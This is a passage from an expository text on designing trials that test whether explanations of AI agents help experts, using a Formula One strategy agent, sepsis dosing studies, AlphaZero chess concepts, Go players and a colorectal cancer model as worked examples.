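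Examples are easy to follow, but the expert has to work out what they have in common. A strategist who sees the agent pit early in three races might conclude that it was avoiding traffic, when it was responding to tyre wear. Stating the condition under which the agent pits early prevents this mistake, as long as the condition is accurate.

### A rule for selecting explanations

Researchers can put these ideas together by asking whether the agent and the expert disagree, whether the disagreement matters, and whether the expert could recognise the situation when it arises. Disagreement and consequence combine into one estimate:

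expected gain per race = number of times the situation arises × share of those times the expert acts differently × average gain from the agent's action

Most of the lap 10 explanation from Bahrain would fail at the start. For example, it shows no disagreement between the agent and strategists about the importance of the lap number. The gap of 4.56 seconds might pass if strategists stop at a different gap from the agent and the difference changes the average finish. The soft tyres on lap 14 would pass only if the agent itself, not just the surrogate tree, would choose them.

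The gain should be in units the expert cares about. The Formula One agent's Q-values are unsuitable, because a drop from 11th to last would not lower them. Average finishing position in a simulator would be a better measure.

Frequency filters also need adjusting. Bastani and colleagues' 10% threshold works in a game where every step involves similar choices. But the Formula One agent stops in only 6.7% of its decisions, so the same filter could remove every rule that describes exactly when it stops. A situation that comes up once a race can be worth explaining if the wrong choice loses the driver several places.

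A large estimated gain can also mean that the agent has overestimated the value of its own action. The more candidate explanations researchers compare, the more likely it is that the one with the largest gain ranks first because of such an error. They should therefore use one set of simulated races to choose the explanation and another to estimate its gain. The new simulations will correct for luck in the first set, but not for errors that the simulator makes every time.

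Finally, the expert must be able to recognise the condition with the information and time she has. The surrogate tree's path for lap 10 has eleven conditions, more than anyone could check during a lap. A researcher could shorten it to two, such as the gap ahead and the time lost to tyre wear, and recalculate the gain over every recorded situation that meets the shorter description. The agent would have acted differently in some of these situations, so the gain will usually fall. If most of the gain remains, the researcher can show a few strategists some race situations on their normal display and ask whether the condition holds in each. If they can't tell, they can't use the explanation even if they believe it.

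## Choose the comparison groups for a trial with experts

Suppose researchers have chosen a promising explanation of when the Formula One agent stops. They show some strategists the agent's recommendation and the explanation, show others only the usual race data, and find that the first group makes better decisions. The explanation may not be the reason, because the first group also knew what the agent would do and might have done just as well by copying it.

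The gain has two parts:

score with both − unaided score = (score with recommendation − unaided score) + (score with both − score with recommendation)

The explanation accounts for only the last bracket, and researchers can measure it only if one group sees the recommendation without reasons. Even then, they can't tell whether the explanation told anyone something new. A strategist may decide better because a familiar chart reminded her to check the gap behind, or because the extra reading made her think for longer.

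### Seven possible groups

The table lists groups that a trial could include, with invented results. Everyone sees the usual race data.

| Group | What the strategist also sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | 60% |
| Colleagues' choices | What other strategists did in similar situations | 65% |
| Recommendation alone | The agent's action | 68% |
| Scrambled explanation | The agent's action, with the explanation of a different decision | 69% |
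| Trend summary | The agent's action, with a short list of trends that strategists already know | 71% |
| Agent-blind explanation | The agent's action, with reasons written by someone who has not examined the agent | 72% |
| Agent's explanation | The agent's action, with the explanation under test | 72% |

Each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | What the difference measures | Points |
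|---|---|---|
| Agent's explanation and unaided | Everything at once | 12 |
| Recommendation alone and unaided | Knowing the agent's action | 8 |
| Recommendation alone and colleagues' choices | What the agent's action adds to common practice | 3 |
| Agent's explanation and recommendation alone | Having an explanation, whatever the reason it helps | 4 |
| Agent's explanation and scrambled explanation | Having an explanation that fits the decision | 3 |
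| Agent's explanation and trend summary | Content beyond a reminder of known trends | 1 |
| Agent's explanation and agent-blind explanation | What came from examining the agent | 0 |

In this example, developers could truthfully report that their tool improved decisions by 12 points, even though eight of those points came from the recommendation and a strategist who had never examined the agent could have supplied the other four.

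Most researchers couldn't recruit enough strategists for all seven groups, so they should choose groups according to the claim they hope to make. Comparison with an unaided group is enough to show that the whole tool helps. To show that the explanation adds something new, they need at least a group given the recommendation alone and a group given the agent-blind explanation. They can also calculate how well someone would do by always following the agent, without taking any of the experts' time.

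### Scrambled explanations

A scrambled explanation is a real explanation attached to the wrong case. It has the same format and vocabulary as the right one, so any difference in results should come from how well the content fits the decision.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment with this control. Participants classified the size of a model's error. Everyone saw the model's inputs, SHAP scores and performance figures. Some also read an explanation of the case written by a language model, and others read one written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the one for a different case, and the differences were not significant. The experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect, because the real explanations could have done anything from reducing the odds of a correct answer by about a third to more than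 doubling them.

People were more confident with the real explanation. They also tended to be more confident with the scrambled one, although the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.051).

A trial can test for both a placebo effect and an effect of the content by giving one group of experts the real explanation, another a scrambled explanation, and a third no explanation. Comparing the scrambled explanation with no explanation tests for a placebo effect, and comparing it with the real explanation tests whether the content has an effect. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) makes the same distinction between "placebo studies" and "placebo-controlled studies".

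The control explanations also have to be believable. In *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021), people in the control group read reasons such as "Alice should attend the first meeting because it is spring". Almost any sensible explanation would look good by comparison. For pit stops, researchers should swap explanations only between decisions with the same recommended action. Otherwise a strategist could read reasons for staying out beside a recommendation to stop.

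Even with a believable control, satisfaction ratings can miss the difference between empty explanations and useful ones. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about equally satisfied with empty explanations and actionable ones, but they scored higher on a puzzle when given the actionable ones.

However, comparing the agent's explanations with scrambled ones can't show whether the agent's only restate what experts already know. Suppose the agent's explanation cites worn tyres and a clear stretch of track to rejoin on, and the scrambled one cites traffic that isn't there. Strategists will probably do better with the agent's explanation, even if any of them could have written it.

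### Two controls for restatement

The trend summary and the agent-blind explanation let researchers compare the agent's explanation with what experts could have supplied themselves. Both are proposals, and neither of the sepsis trials described below included them.

Researchers write a trend summary by condensing the claims that nearly every expert already believed at baseline into a few lines, such as "worn tyres mean an earlier stop" and "a stop loses less time under a safety car". They show the same lines with every recommendation. If strategists do as well with this list as with the agent's explanation, the developers could replace the explanation with a printed checklist.

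An agent-blind explanation is specific to each decision. Researchers show an outside strategist the race situation and the recommended action, and ask her why a sensible agent might choose it. She doesn't see the agent's Q-values, its other decisions or any analysis of its network. If the agent's explanation is a bar chart of important inputs, she draws a bar chart of the inputs she expects to matter.

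Each control covers one part of a restatement. The trend summary contains what experts already believed. The agent-blind explanation contains what one expert expected of the agent, because that expert has to guess the agent's reasons when writing it.

The person who writes the agent-blind explanations should be as skilled as the participants. Otherwise, the agent's explanation might do better only because a novice wrote the alternative. A language model could write many such explanations, but they wouldn't be agent-blind if its training data included the developers' papers.

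Researchers should also present every explanation the same way. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a study in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. Researchers could tell every participant beforehand that some explanations come from the agent and others don't, without saying which, and reveal the sources afterwards.

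If experts do equally well with the agent's explanation and the agent-blind one, the group given only the recommendation shows whether either explanation helped. If that group does worse than the other two, the reasons helped but examining the agent added nothing. If all three groups do equally well, neither explanation helped.

It also helps to separately score the decisions where the agent's recommendation is wrong. A good strategist can invent a plausible reason for almost any action, perhaps even the agent's three quick stops at Abu Dhabi. A faithful explanation might show that the agent was responding to something irrelevant. The two kinds of explanation could therefore score the same on average even if the faithful one better helped strategists reject bad advice.

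### 86 doctors and a sepsis agent

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) compared four groups of this kind in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

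The agent in the trial, the AI Clinician, had learned from the records of 17,083 patients to recommend doses of both. It assigns each patient to one of 750 states, each covering patients with similar measurements, and recommends the doses it estimates will lead to the best outcomes.

The researchers recruited 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients on a screen that resembled hospital records, and the first four were for practice. For some patients, they saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw the range of doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same state, the agent's recommended doses, or the agent's doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that had contributed most to the agent's choice of state. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, each with different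 patients.

The outcome was how far the doses moved from those that unaided doctors prescribed for the same patient:

| Extra information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| Agent's doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| Agent's doses and explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

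The agent's doses influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no measurable additional effect. If Nagendran and colleagues had compared explained recommendations only with no aid, they would have found a significant shift of 85 ml per hour and might have attributed it to the explanation. The shifts measure size but not direction, so they include chance differences between doctors. The 70 ml shift for colleagues' doses therefore isn't evidence that seeing those doses had an effect.

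Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations low, at an average of 2.22 out of 5 among trainees and 1.97 among senior doctors. The ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained recommendations, so the researchers could not have used them to identify which doctors the explanations influenced.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanation had so little effect. The recommendation alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go, or the explanation may have been too basic to persuade them. Another possible reason is that the explanation showed why the agent put a patient in a particular state, but not why patients in that state should receive the recommended dose. The researchers produced it by ranking each patient's measurements by how close they were to the average for that state.

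Several doctors commented that the measurements listed in the explanation didn't seem physiologically plausible. This suggests that they found the explanation strange rather than familiar, so its failure isn't evidence that it restated what they already knew. An agent-blind list from another intensive care doctor would have helped identify the cause. If that list had moved doctors closer to the agent's doses, the content of the agent's explanation would have been a likely cause of its failure.

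### Influence is not improvement

A dose shift measures only how much a doctor was influenced, so a move from a good dose to a bad one counts the same as the reverse. Nagendran and colleagues couldn't score the prescriptions as right or wrong because doctors have no agreed best treatment for these patients. The agent's doses can't serve as the correct answers either, since critics point out that they often differ from doctors' best understanding of treatment.

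Counting how often experts agree with the agent has the same problem, and it also misses partial changes. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study of 24 intensive care clinicians who used a version of the same agent. The clinicians thought aloud while making decisions about four patients. They received no advice for one patient, a bare recommendation for another, a recommendation with a feature importance chart for a third, and a recommendation with five ranked alternatives for the last.

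Compared with the bare recommendation, the feature importance chart raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of how much it increased their confidence by 1.08 points. But they chose the agent's treatment about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they had no advice. Everyone saw the four conditions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the tool could account for some of the higher ratings.

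The recordings showed influence that the agreement rate did not capture. Half of the clinicians "negotiated" with the advice, for example by accepting the fluid and rejecting the vasopressor, or by delaying one of the two. A strategist could similarly accept the agent's choice of tyre but stop two laps later. Researchers should therefore record which parts of a recommendation an expert adopts, as well as whether she follows all of it.

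Eight of the clinicians said they expected the AI to repeat the treatment guidelines. One reported "rapidly losing faith" in it when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure the clinician didn't consider low. A trial that rewards agreement could therefore favour explanations that repeat what experts already think.

### A trial that scored the decisions

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used specialists' ratings to measure the quality of decisions. They selected six difficult cases with 14 to 16 possible treatments each. Five specialists with 15 to 22 years of intensive care experience rated every treatment without seeing any AI advice. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if no other treatment for that case had a higher rating.

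They then ran a preregistered trial with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. The advice came from a different system, which finds the 100 moments in past patients' care most similar to the current one and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, a few treatments to consider or a few to avoid. Each physician decided four to six cases, including one without advice.

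| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given one recommended treatment did significantly better than those given options to avoid (p = 0.002). They also did 9.2 percentage points better than physicians given no advice, but this difference was not significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077).

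Unaided physicians are the fairer comparison for judging whether the advice helped. They were right 47.1% of the time, and the gain over them may be due to chance. The paper's summary emphasises the contrast between 56.3% and 31.8%, which shows that the physicians didn't follow the advice blindly. But someone who ignored the advice entirely, and so was right as often as the unaided physicians, would also have scored above 31.8%.

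Sivaraman and colleagues think physicians improved on poor recommendations by adapting them. When the advice was poor, 38.8% of physicians shown one recommended treatment chose a plan one step away from it, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians (p = 0.09). A plan one step away might keep the same amount of fluid but add one vasopressor. These plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. But there were only six cases, so the best treatment may have been close to the poor recommendation by chance.

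Seven physicians, five of whom had seen one recommended treatment, wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. If thinking harder accounts for the gain, a reminder to reconsider might work as well as the advice. A trial could test this by showing one group a trend summary without a recommendation.

The researchers varied the form of the advice, not its explanation, so the trial can't show whether giving reasons would have helped. Its method of having a panel score decisions would also suit a trial of explanations. But a panel can share the participants' blind spots, and would mark down an unfamiliar treatment even if it were better. In race strategy, researchers could compare a panel's ratings with simulated finishes.

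### Which cases to include

Sivaraman and colleagues chose complex cases because they think AI advice in typical cases may mostly substitute for existing guidelines. The complex cases left plenty of room for improvement, since unaided physicians were right less than half the time and chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case.

But the agent may be least reliable in the same cases. Before the trial, Sivaraman and colleagues tested their system on the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that following its advice would have led to better outcomes overall than the original doctors' decisions. The advantage disappeared in patients with widely differing plausible treatments and in those with abnormal results in many organ systems. It did not shrink significantly in the most severely ill patients, which suggests that severity and complexity differ.

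A similar distinction applies to race strategy. A decision near the end of a close race may feel important but be easy. Other decisions can be hard because making a pit stop and staying out lead to almost the same average finish, so a better choice gains little. The most useful cases are ones where strategists disagree with one another and the choices lead to clearly different finishes in a simulator.

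Researchers can also look for cases where experts disagree with the agent, but old records may not identify these reliably. In their 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what doctors had usually done. In two of the four cases, the recommendation matched what most of the senior physicians in the study chose without advice. Only a few physicians saw each case unaided, so this may be chance, but it is a good reason to check what current experts choose before the trial.

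A trial that includes only hard cases can't show the average benefit. If an explanation improves accuracy by nine points in hard cases and not at all in others, and one decision in ten is hard, the average gain is 0.9 points. Nagendran and colleagues chose 12 patients to cover different levels of agreement between the agent and doctors, and 12 to represent typical patients with sepsis. A similar mixture would let researchers report hard and ordinary cases separately and combine the results according to how often each occurs.

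Some workplaces already select the hard cases. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the participants were analysts who check payments to an online retailer for fraud. They review only payments for which a model's risk score is inconclusive, so a trial that used their normal work would automatically concentrate on hard cases.

### What the meta-analyses compare

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. The experiments produced 370 effect sizes because many tested several conditions. The 2026 version of *Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo and colleagues, wrongly describes the analysis as covering 370 studies, more than three times the actual number of experiments.

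On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations and more on factors such as how people and AI divide the work.

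The evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison of a recommendation with and without reasons. The analysis compares experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't, and these may also have differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. It groups all explanations together, so many restatements could hide the effect of a few explanations that told people something new.

A newer analysis found a different result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People gained more from using AI, compared with working alone, when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). But this again compares different experiments, and the researchers did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They regard the result as a hypothesis for future trials.

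The outcome in that result is also the gain over unaided people, which includes the effect of the AI's answer. If the systems that gave explanations also gave better answers, they would have produced larger gains even if nobody read the explanations. Checking this would require the AI's score when working alone, but only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with that score.

### Assigning people or cases

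Outside medicine, some studies with professionals are still at an earlier stage. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic while a display showed which aircraft the agents considered relevant. The controllers thought aloud as they watched, and noticed that Hawk gave too much weight to the risk of one aircraft catching up with another when their speeds differed by only 12 knots. Sessions like these are good for finding faults and improving a display. To learn whether the display made the fault easier to spot, researchers would need other controllers to watch the same traffic without the display.

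*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a fraud detection experiment with professional analysts. The organisation had only three analysts, so the researchers randomised transactions instead of people, and each analyst worked under different conditions on different transactions. This design removes differences in skill between groups, which could easily hide the effect of an explanation with so few people. But it can't show whether explanations help some kinds of analyst more than others.

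Randomising cases also causes a problem when an explanation teaches something. Suppose a strategist learns from one explanation that she has been ignoring traffic behind the car. She will still know this in cases without an explanation, so her decisions there will improve too. The more she learns, the smaller the measured benefit of the explanation. Both sepsis trials could have had this problem, because their participants made decisions with and without advice in the same session.

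Assigning each strategist to a single group avoids the problem but requires more strategists. If too few are available, researchers can collect all the unaided decisions before anyone sees an explanation. They then need some strategists to do a second set of cases without explanations, because people may improve through practice alone.

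## Test whether experts keep what they learned when the explanation is gone

A trial with the right comparison groups can show that an explanation helps experts while they are looking at it, but not that they understood anything. A driver can follow a satnav across a strange city, make every turn correctly and still be lost without it the next day. Similarly, a strategist could read that the agent is stopping because of traffic behind the car, decide to stop as well, and never learn to notice that traffic without the explanation.

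Developers who claim that the agent taught experts something about racing therefore need a transfer test.

### How a transfer test works

The expert first decides a set of cases alone, which gives a baseline. She then studies the agent's decisions with their explanations. Next she decides new cases that call for the ideas in those explanations, without seeing any explanation or the agent's recommendation. She decides another new set a few weeks later, because a test on the same day may measure only short-term memory.

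The new cases should look different from the ones the strategist studied. If the lesson was about traffic on lap 14 in Bahrain, she could pass a test about lap 15 in Bahrain from memory. At another track, on other tyres, she has to recognise the problem herself. Some cases should also resemble the lesson but have a different answer, so that a strategist who has learned only to pit earlier will get them wrong.

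Researchers can also test whether people improve at decisions the lesson didn't mention. In the kitchen game, people who learned that the server should cook twice often worked out other parts of the best strategy, which is better evidence of understanding than following the tip.

### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

One test of this kind involved four of the world's best chess players and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a search procedure that explores possible continuations.

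AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the values inside its network. So an idea picked at random from the network could be one that any grandmaster already knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives chess players' scores.

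Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v, and multiply the two lists together to measure how strongly a position shows the concept. To find v, they compare a sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with one that it rejected. The concept should be at least as strong at every step t of the preferred sequence:

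v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

They reverse the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Many lists could meet the condition, so they choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. They also add rejected sequences that branch off at later moves, so that v is less likely to capture noise or a mixture of ideas.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through the network. They then counted the independent directions in which the resulting activations varied, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They chose two layers. One had 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, and the other had 6,771 and 6,544.

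They also concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. Choosing these positions favoured ideas the program learned late in training.

### Filtering for ideas that are teachable and new

Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues tested them on a machine before involving people. For each concept, they collected positions in which v also separated the preferred moves from the rejected ones. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the teacher's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

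They trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less, so the first student's improvement didn't come merely from seeing a stronger player's moves. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each v from the main directions in human games, and again from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was more accurate for every number of directions they used. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

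The novelty filter measures what people play, as AlphaZero's network represents it, which isn't quite the same as what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it, so the players' baseline scores are a necessary check.

### What the grandmasters did

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in total, and attempted four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four after. Schut and colleagues randomly chose which puzzles came first.

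In the first phase, the players looked for the best move in each puzzle without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero preferred. These examples were the only explanation they received. Nobody named or described the concepts, or labelled which puzzles illustrated which concept. In the third phase, the players solved new puzzles on the same concepts without help. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

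| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes here come from the raw scores. The article gives 6 points for the fourth player, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

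In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to provoke Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour helps White because the pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which lets White give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

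Schut and colleagues argue that the novelty lies in combining familiar chess ideas, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a queen, in positions where they go against human principles. The grandmasters described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural". Hindsight usually makes an idea feel more familiar than it was, so these comments are some evidence of novelty, but the low scores before the lesson are better evidence.

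### Could something other than the concepts explain the gain?

Schut and colleagues do not describe a human control group or a delayed test. They call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions.

Luck is a possible but weak explanation. If each player were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in sixteen, and the possibility of ties makes this less likely. A player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle has about a 41% chance of doing better on a second set of 12, and four such players would all improve only about 3% of the time. This luck includes differences in difficulty between the sets, because the order of the puzzles was random.

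The article's statistics overstate the evidence. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, a ratio of about seven. But scores improved on eight concepts, tied on three and declined on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Those results imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which makes the ratio at most 2.7. Even this lower ratio assumes that the 13 concepts are independent, although they came from only four people.

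None of these calculations accounts for anything that raises every player's score. If practice alone gave each player an 80% chance of improving, all four would improve 41% of the time. World champions have already solved many puzzles, so another dozen probably wouldn't make them much better at chess, but the practice might have made them better at this particular test.

The second phase could have taught the players that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues call this possibility priming, but argue that top players are less prone to it because they already search for moves that aren't obvious. That's a reasonable argument, but the first player's scores could fit either account. After solving none of 12 puzzles and then seeing 12 strange solutions, that player had good reason to change approach, whether or not the concepts made sense.

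The scoring also makes it hard to tell whether the players learned about chess or about AlphaZero. AlphaZero is stronger than any human, so its moves are usually worth learning. But a player could have become better at guessing its moves without understanding why they work, and one who found a different move of almost equal strength would have scored nothing. Researchers could avoid this by using another strong program, such as Stockfish, to measure how much worse each player's move was than the best one.

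### Three comparisons that would settle it

Researchers could assign concepts to players at random and test everyone on all of them. Each player would then be taught half the concepts, and the other half would serve as a control:

effect of the lesson = gain on taught concepts − gain on untaught concepts

Suppose a player's score rises from 25% to 47% on the taught concepts and from 25% to 40% on untaught ones. Then 15 points of the 22-point gain on the taught concepts could come from practice or priming, and only seven from learning those concepts. Each concept would be taught to some players and not others, so an unusually easy concept wouldn't distort the result.

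This comparison might underestimate how much the experts learned, because a person who learned something general would improve on the untaught concepts too. AlphaZero's machine student also got better at random positions after training on a single concept.

The test should also include positions that look similar but don't use the concept, where the natural move is best. Players who understood the concept should still find that move, but players who learned only to distrust obvious moves would do worse than before. Race strategists would similarly be tested on situations that resemble the lesson but where the car should stay out.

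A separate group could study AlphaZero's moves in random positions for the same amount of time. Schut and colleagues used this control for the machine student but not for people. If this group did as well on the concept puzzles as the players who studied the concepts, a good selection of AlphaZero's games would be enough, without extracting concepts.

World champions have little time for extra puzzles. Less accomplished grandmasters would be easier to recruit, but Schut and colleagues chose the best players because they thought others might not be able to learn something beyond human knowledge. A weaker player could also improve by learning an idea that champions already know, so the improvement would not show that the idea was new to chess.

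No one seems to have independently repeated the experiment with human players. The puzzles are public, so another team could do this without access to AlphaZero, whose code and games have not been released. The team would need to ask the players whether they had seen the puzzles before.

### What Go players learned without formal explanations

Professional Go players have been learning from strong programs for years, mostly by studying their moves. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They found that players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that had never appeared in earlier games, and these novel moves became associated with better decisions.

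*Computers and chess masters*, a review, reports that the quality of decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

The review also describes a natural experiment in South Korea. Go players serving in the army had no access to the program and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is stronger evidence than the overall trend because both groups lived through the same period. But a significant improvement in only one group doesn't establish that the groups improved by different amounts, and military service probably also reduced the soldiers' practice time.

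In some ways these records are a better transfer test than the chess study, because professionals normally compete without a program's help, the games are new, and the improvement lasted for years. But the records can't show how much the players understood. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions.

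Copying is easiest in the opening, where the same positions recur and a player can memorise the program's replies. Even a move no human had played before might be one the player learned from a program at home. Researchers could check for this by measuring only the decisions players make after a game has left the sequences professionals commonly study. If players still do better there, memorised moves are a less likely explanation.

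Experts may learn a great deal from using an agent without explanations. A test of whether explanations teach them more should therefore include a comparison group that spends the same number of hours with the agent but gets no explanations. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that programs have become ubiquitous in serious study of Go, where players use them to learn and to review their games. A strategist might similarly learn by trying out situations on the Formula One agent and watching what it does.

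### A tumour feature that pathologists could recognise

In medicine, experts have learned to see something that a model picked out, although the model made predictions and was not an agent. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict survival from images of tumour tissue. They used a second model to sort small patches of the images into 200 groups by appearance, and checked which groups were associated with high predicted risk.

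The group with the highest risk showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The amount of this feature in a patient's images predicted survival well on its own. In the more recent of two sets of patients, it scored 0.682 and the full program scored 0.686, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Wulczyn and colleagues then asked five people whether each of 200 patches contained the feature. The two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the three non-pathologists were right 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% of the time.

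These scores show that people can recognise the feature reliably, which they must do before they can use it. But the non-pathologists did at least as well, so the task probably depended more on matching images than on medical understanding. Wulczyn and colleagues report no test of the participants before they learned about the feature. They say further work is needed to find out whether pathologists' own scoring of whole cases predicts survival. In a fuller transfer test, pathologists would judge patients' risk from new images before and after the lesson, and researchers would compare their answers with what happened to the patients.

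It's also unclear how new the feature was. Nine standard clinical and tissue measures accounted for only 18% of the variation in the program's risk scores. Much of the rest could be new, but some may reflect things pathologists already know that the database didn't include. The researchers couldn't examine several known warning signs, including tumour budding, in which small groups of cells break away from the edge of a tumour. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, which covers more than 4,000 patients, found that budding and contact between tumour cells and fat were both associated with higher scores from models of this kind.

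Pathologists have also described contact between tumour and fat from their own observations. The meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* reports substantial overlap between their feature and the one that models found. A pathologist who already knew the feature her colleagues had described could have scored 90% on the patches without learning anything from the program. Only a test beforehand would have distinguished her from someone who had learned the feature that day.

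## Check whether a surprising explanation is true

A transfer test can show that an expert has learned something, but she can learn a false rule as thoroughly as a true one. Explanations that restate what experts all believe carry little of this risk, because experts usually have good grounds for those beliefs, but explanations that tell them something new need more checking.

### Approval and surprise can both mislead

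Experts tend to trust advice that agrees with them. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists placed more trust in an AI's recommendations for prioritising patients, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. In *‘Just like I thought’*, police officers followed recommendations that confirmed what they already thought, and explanations had no effect on their trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes similar confirmation bias among 12 experts and 180 members of the public who used a predictive policing system, and no form of explanation helped them trust it appropriately.

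Developers who keep the explanations that experts approve of will therefore tend to keep restatements of what experts already know, and they may keep false explanations too. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed that misleading explanations could persuade domain experts to trust a problematic model.

Choosing the explanations with the highest surprise scores creates the opposite problem, because errors are surprising as well. Suppose a tool reports 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If an expert gives a claim a probability p beforehand, then after the tool reports it the probability should be

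0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise it further:

| Probability beforehand | After the tool reports the claim | After a second check agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 45% |

If 100 familiar claims are each 90% likely to be true and 100 strange ones are each 10% likely, the tool would report 82 of the familiar claims, 81 of them true, and 18 of the strange ones, nine of them true. An expert can reasonably doubt the strange claims, but if she rejects them all, she loses the nine true ones, from which she could have learned the most.

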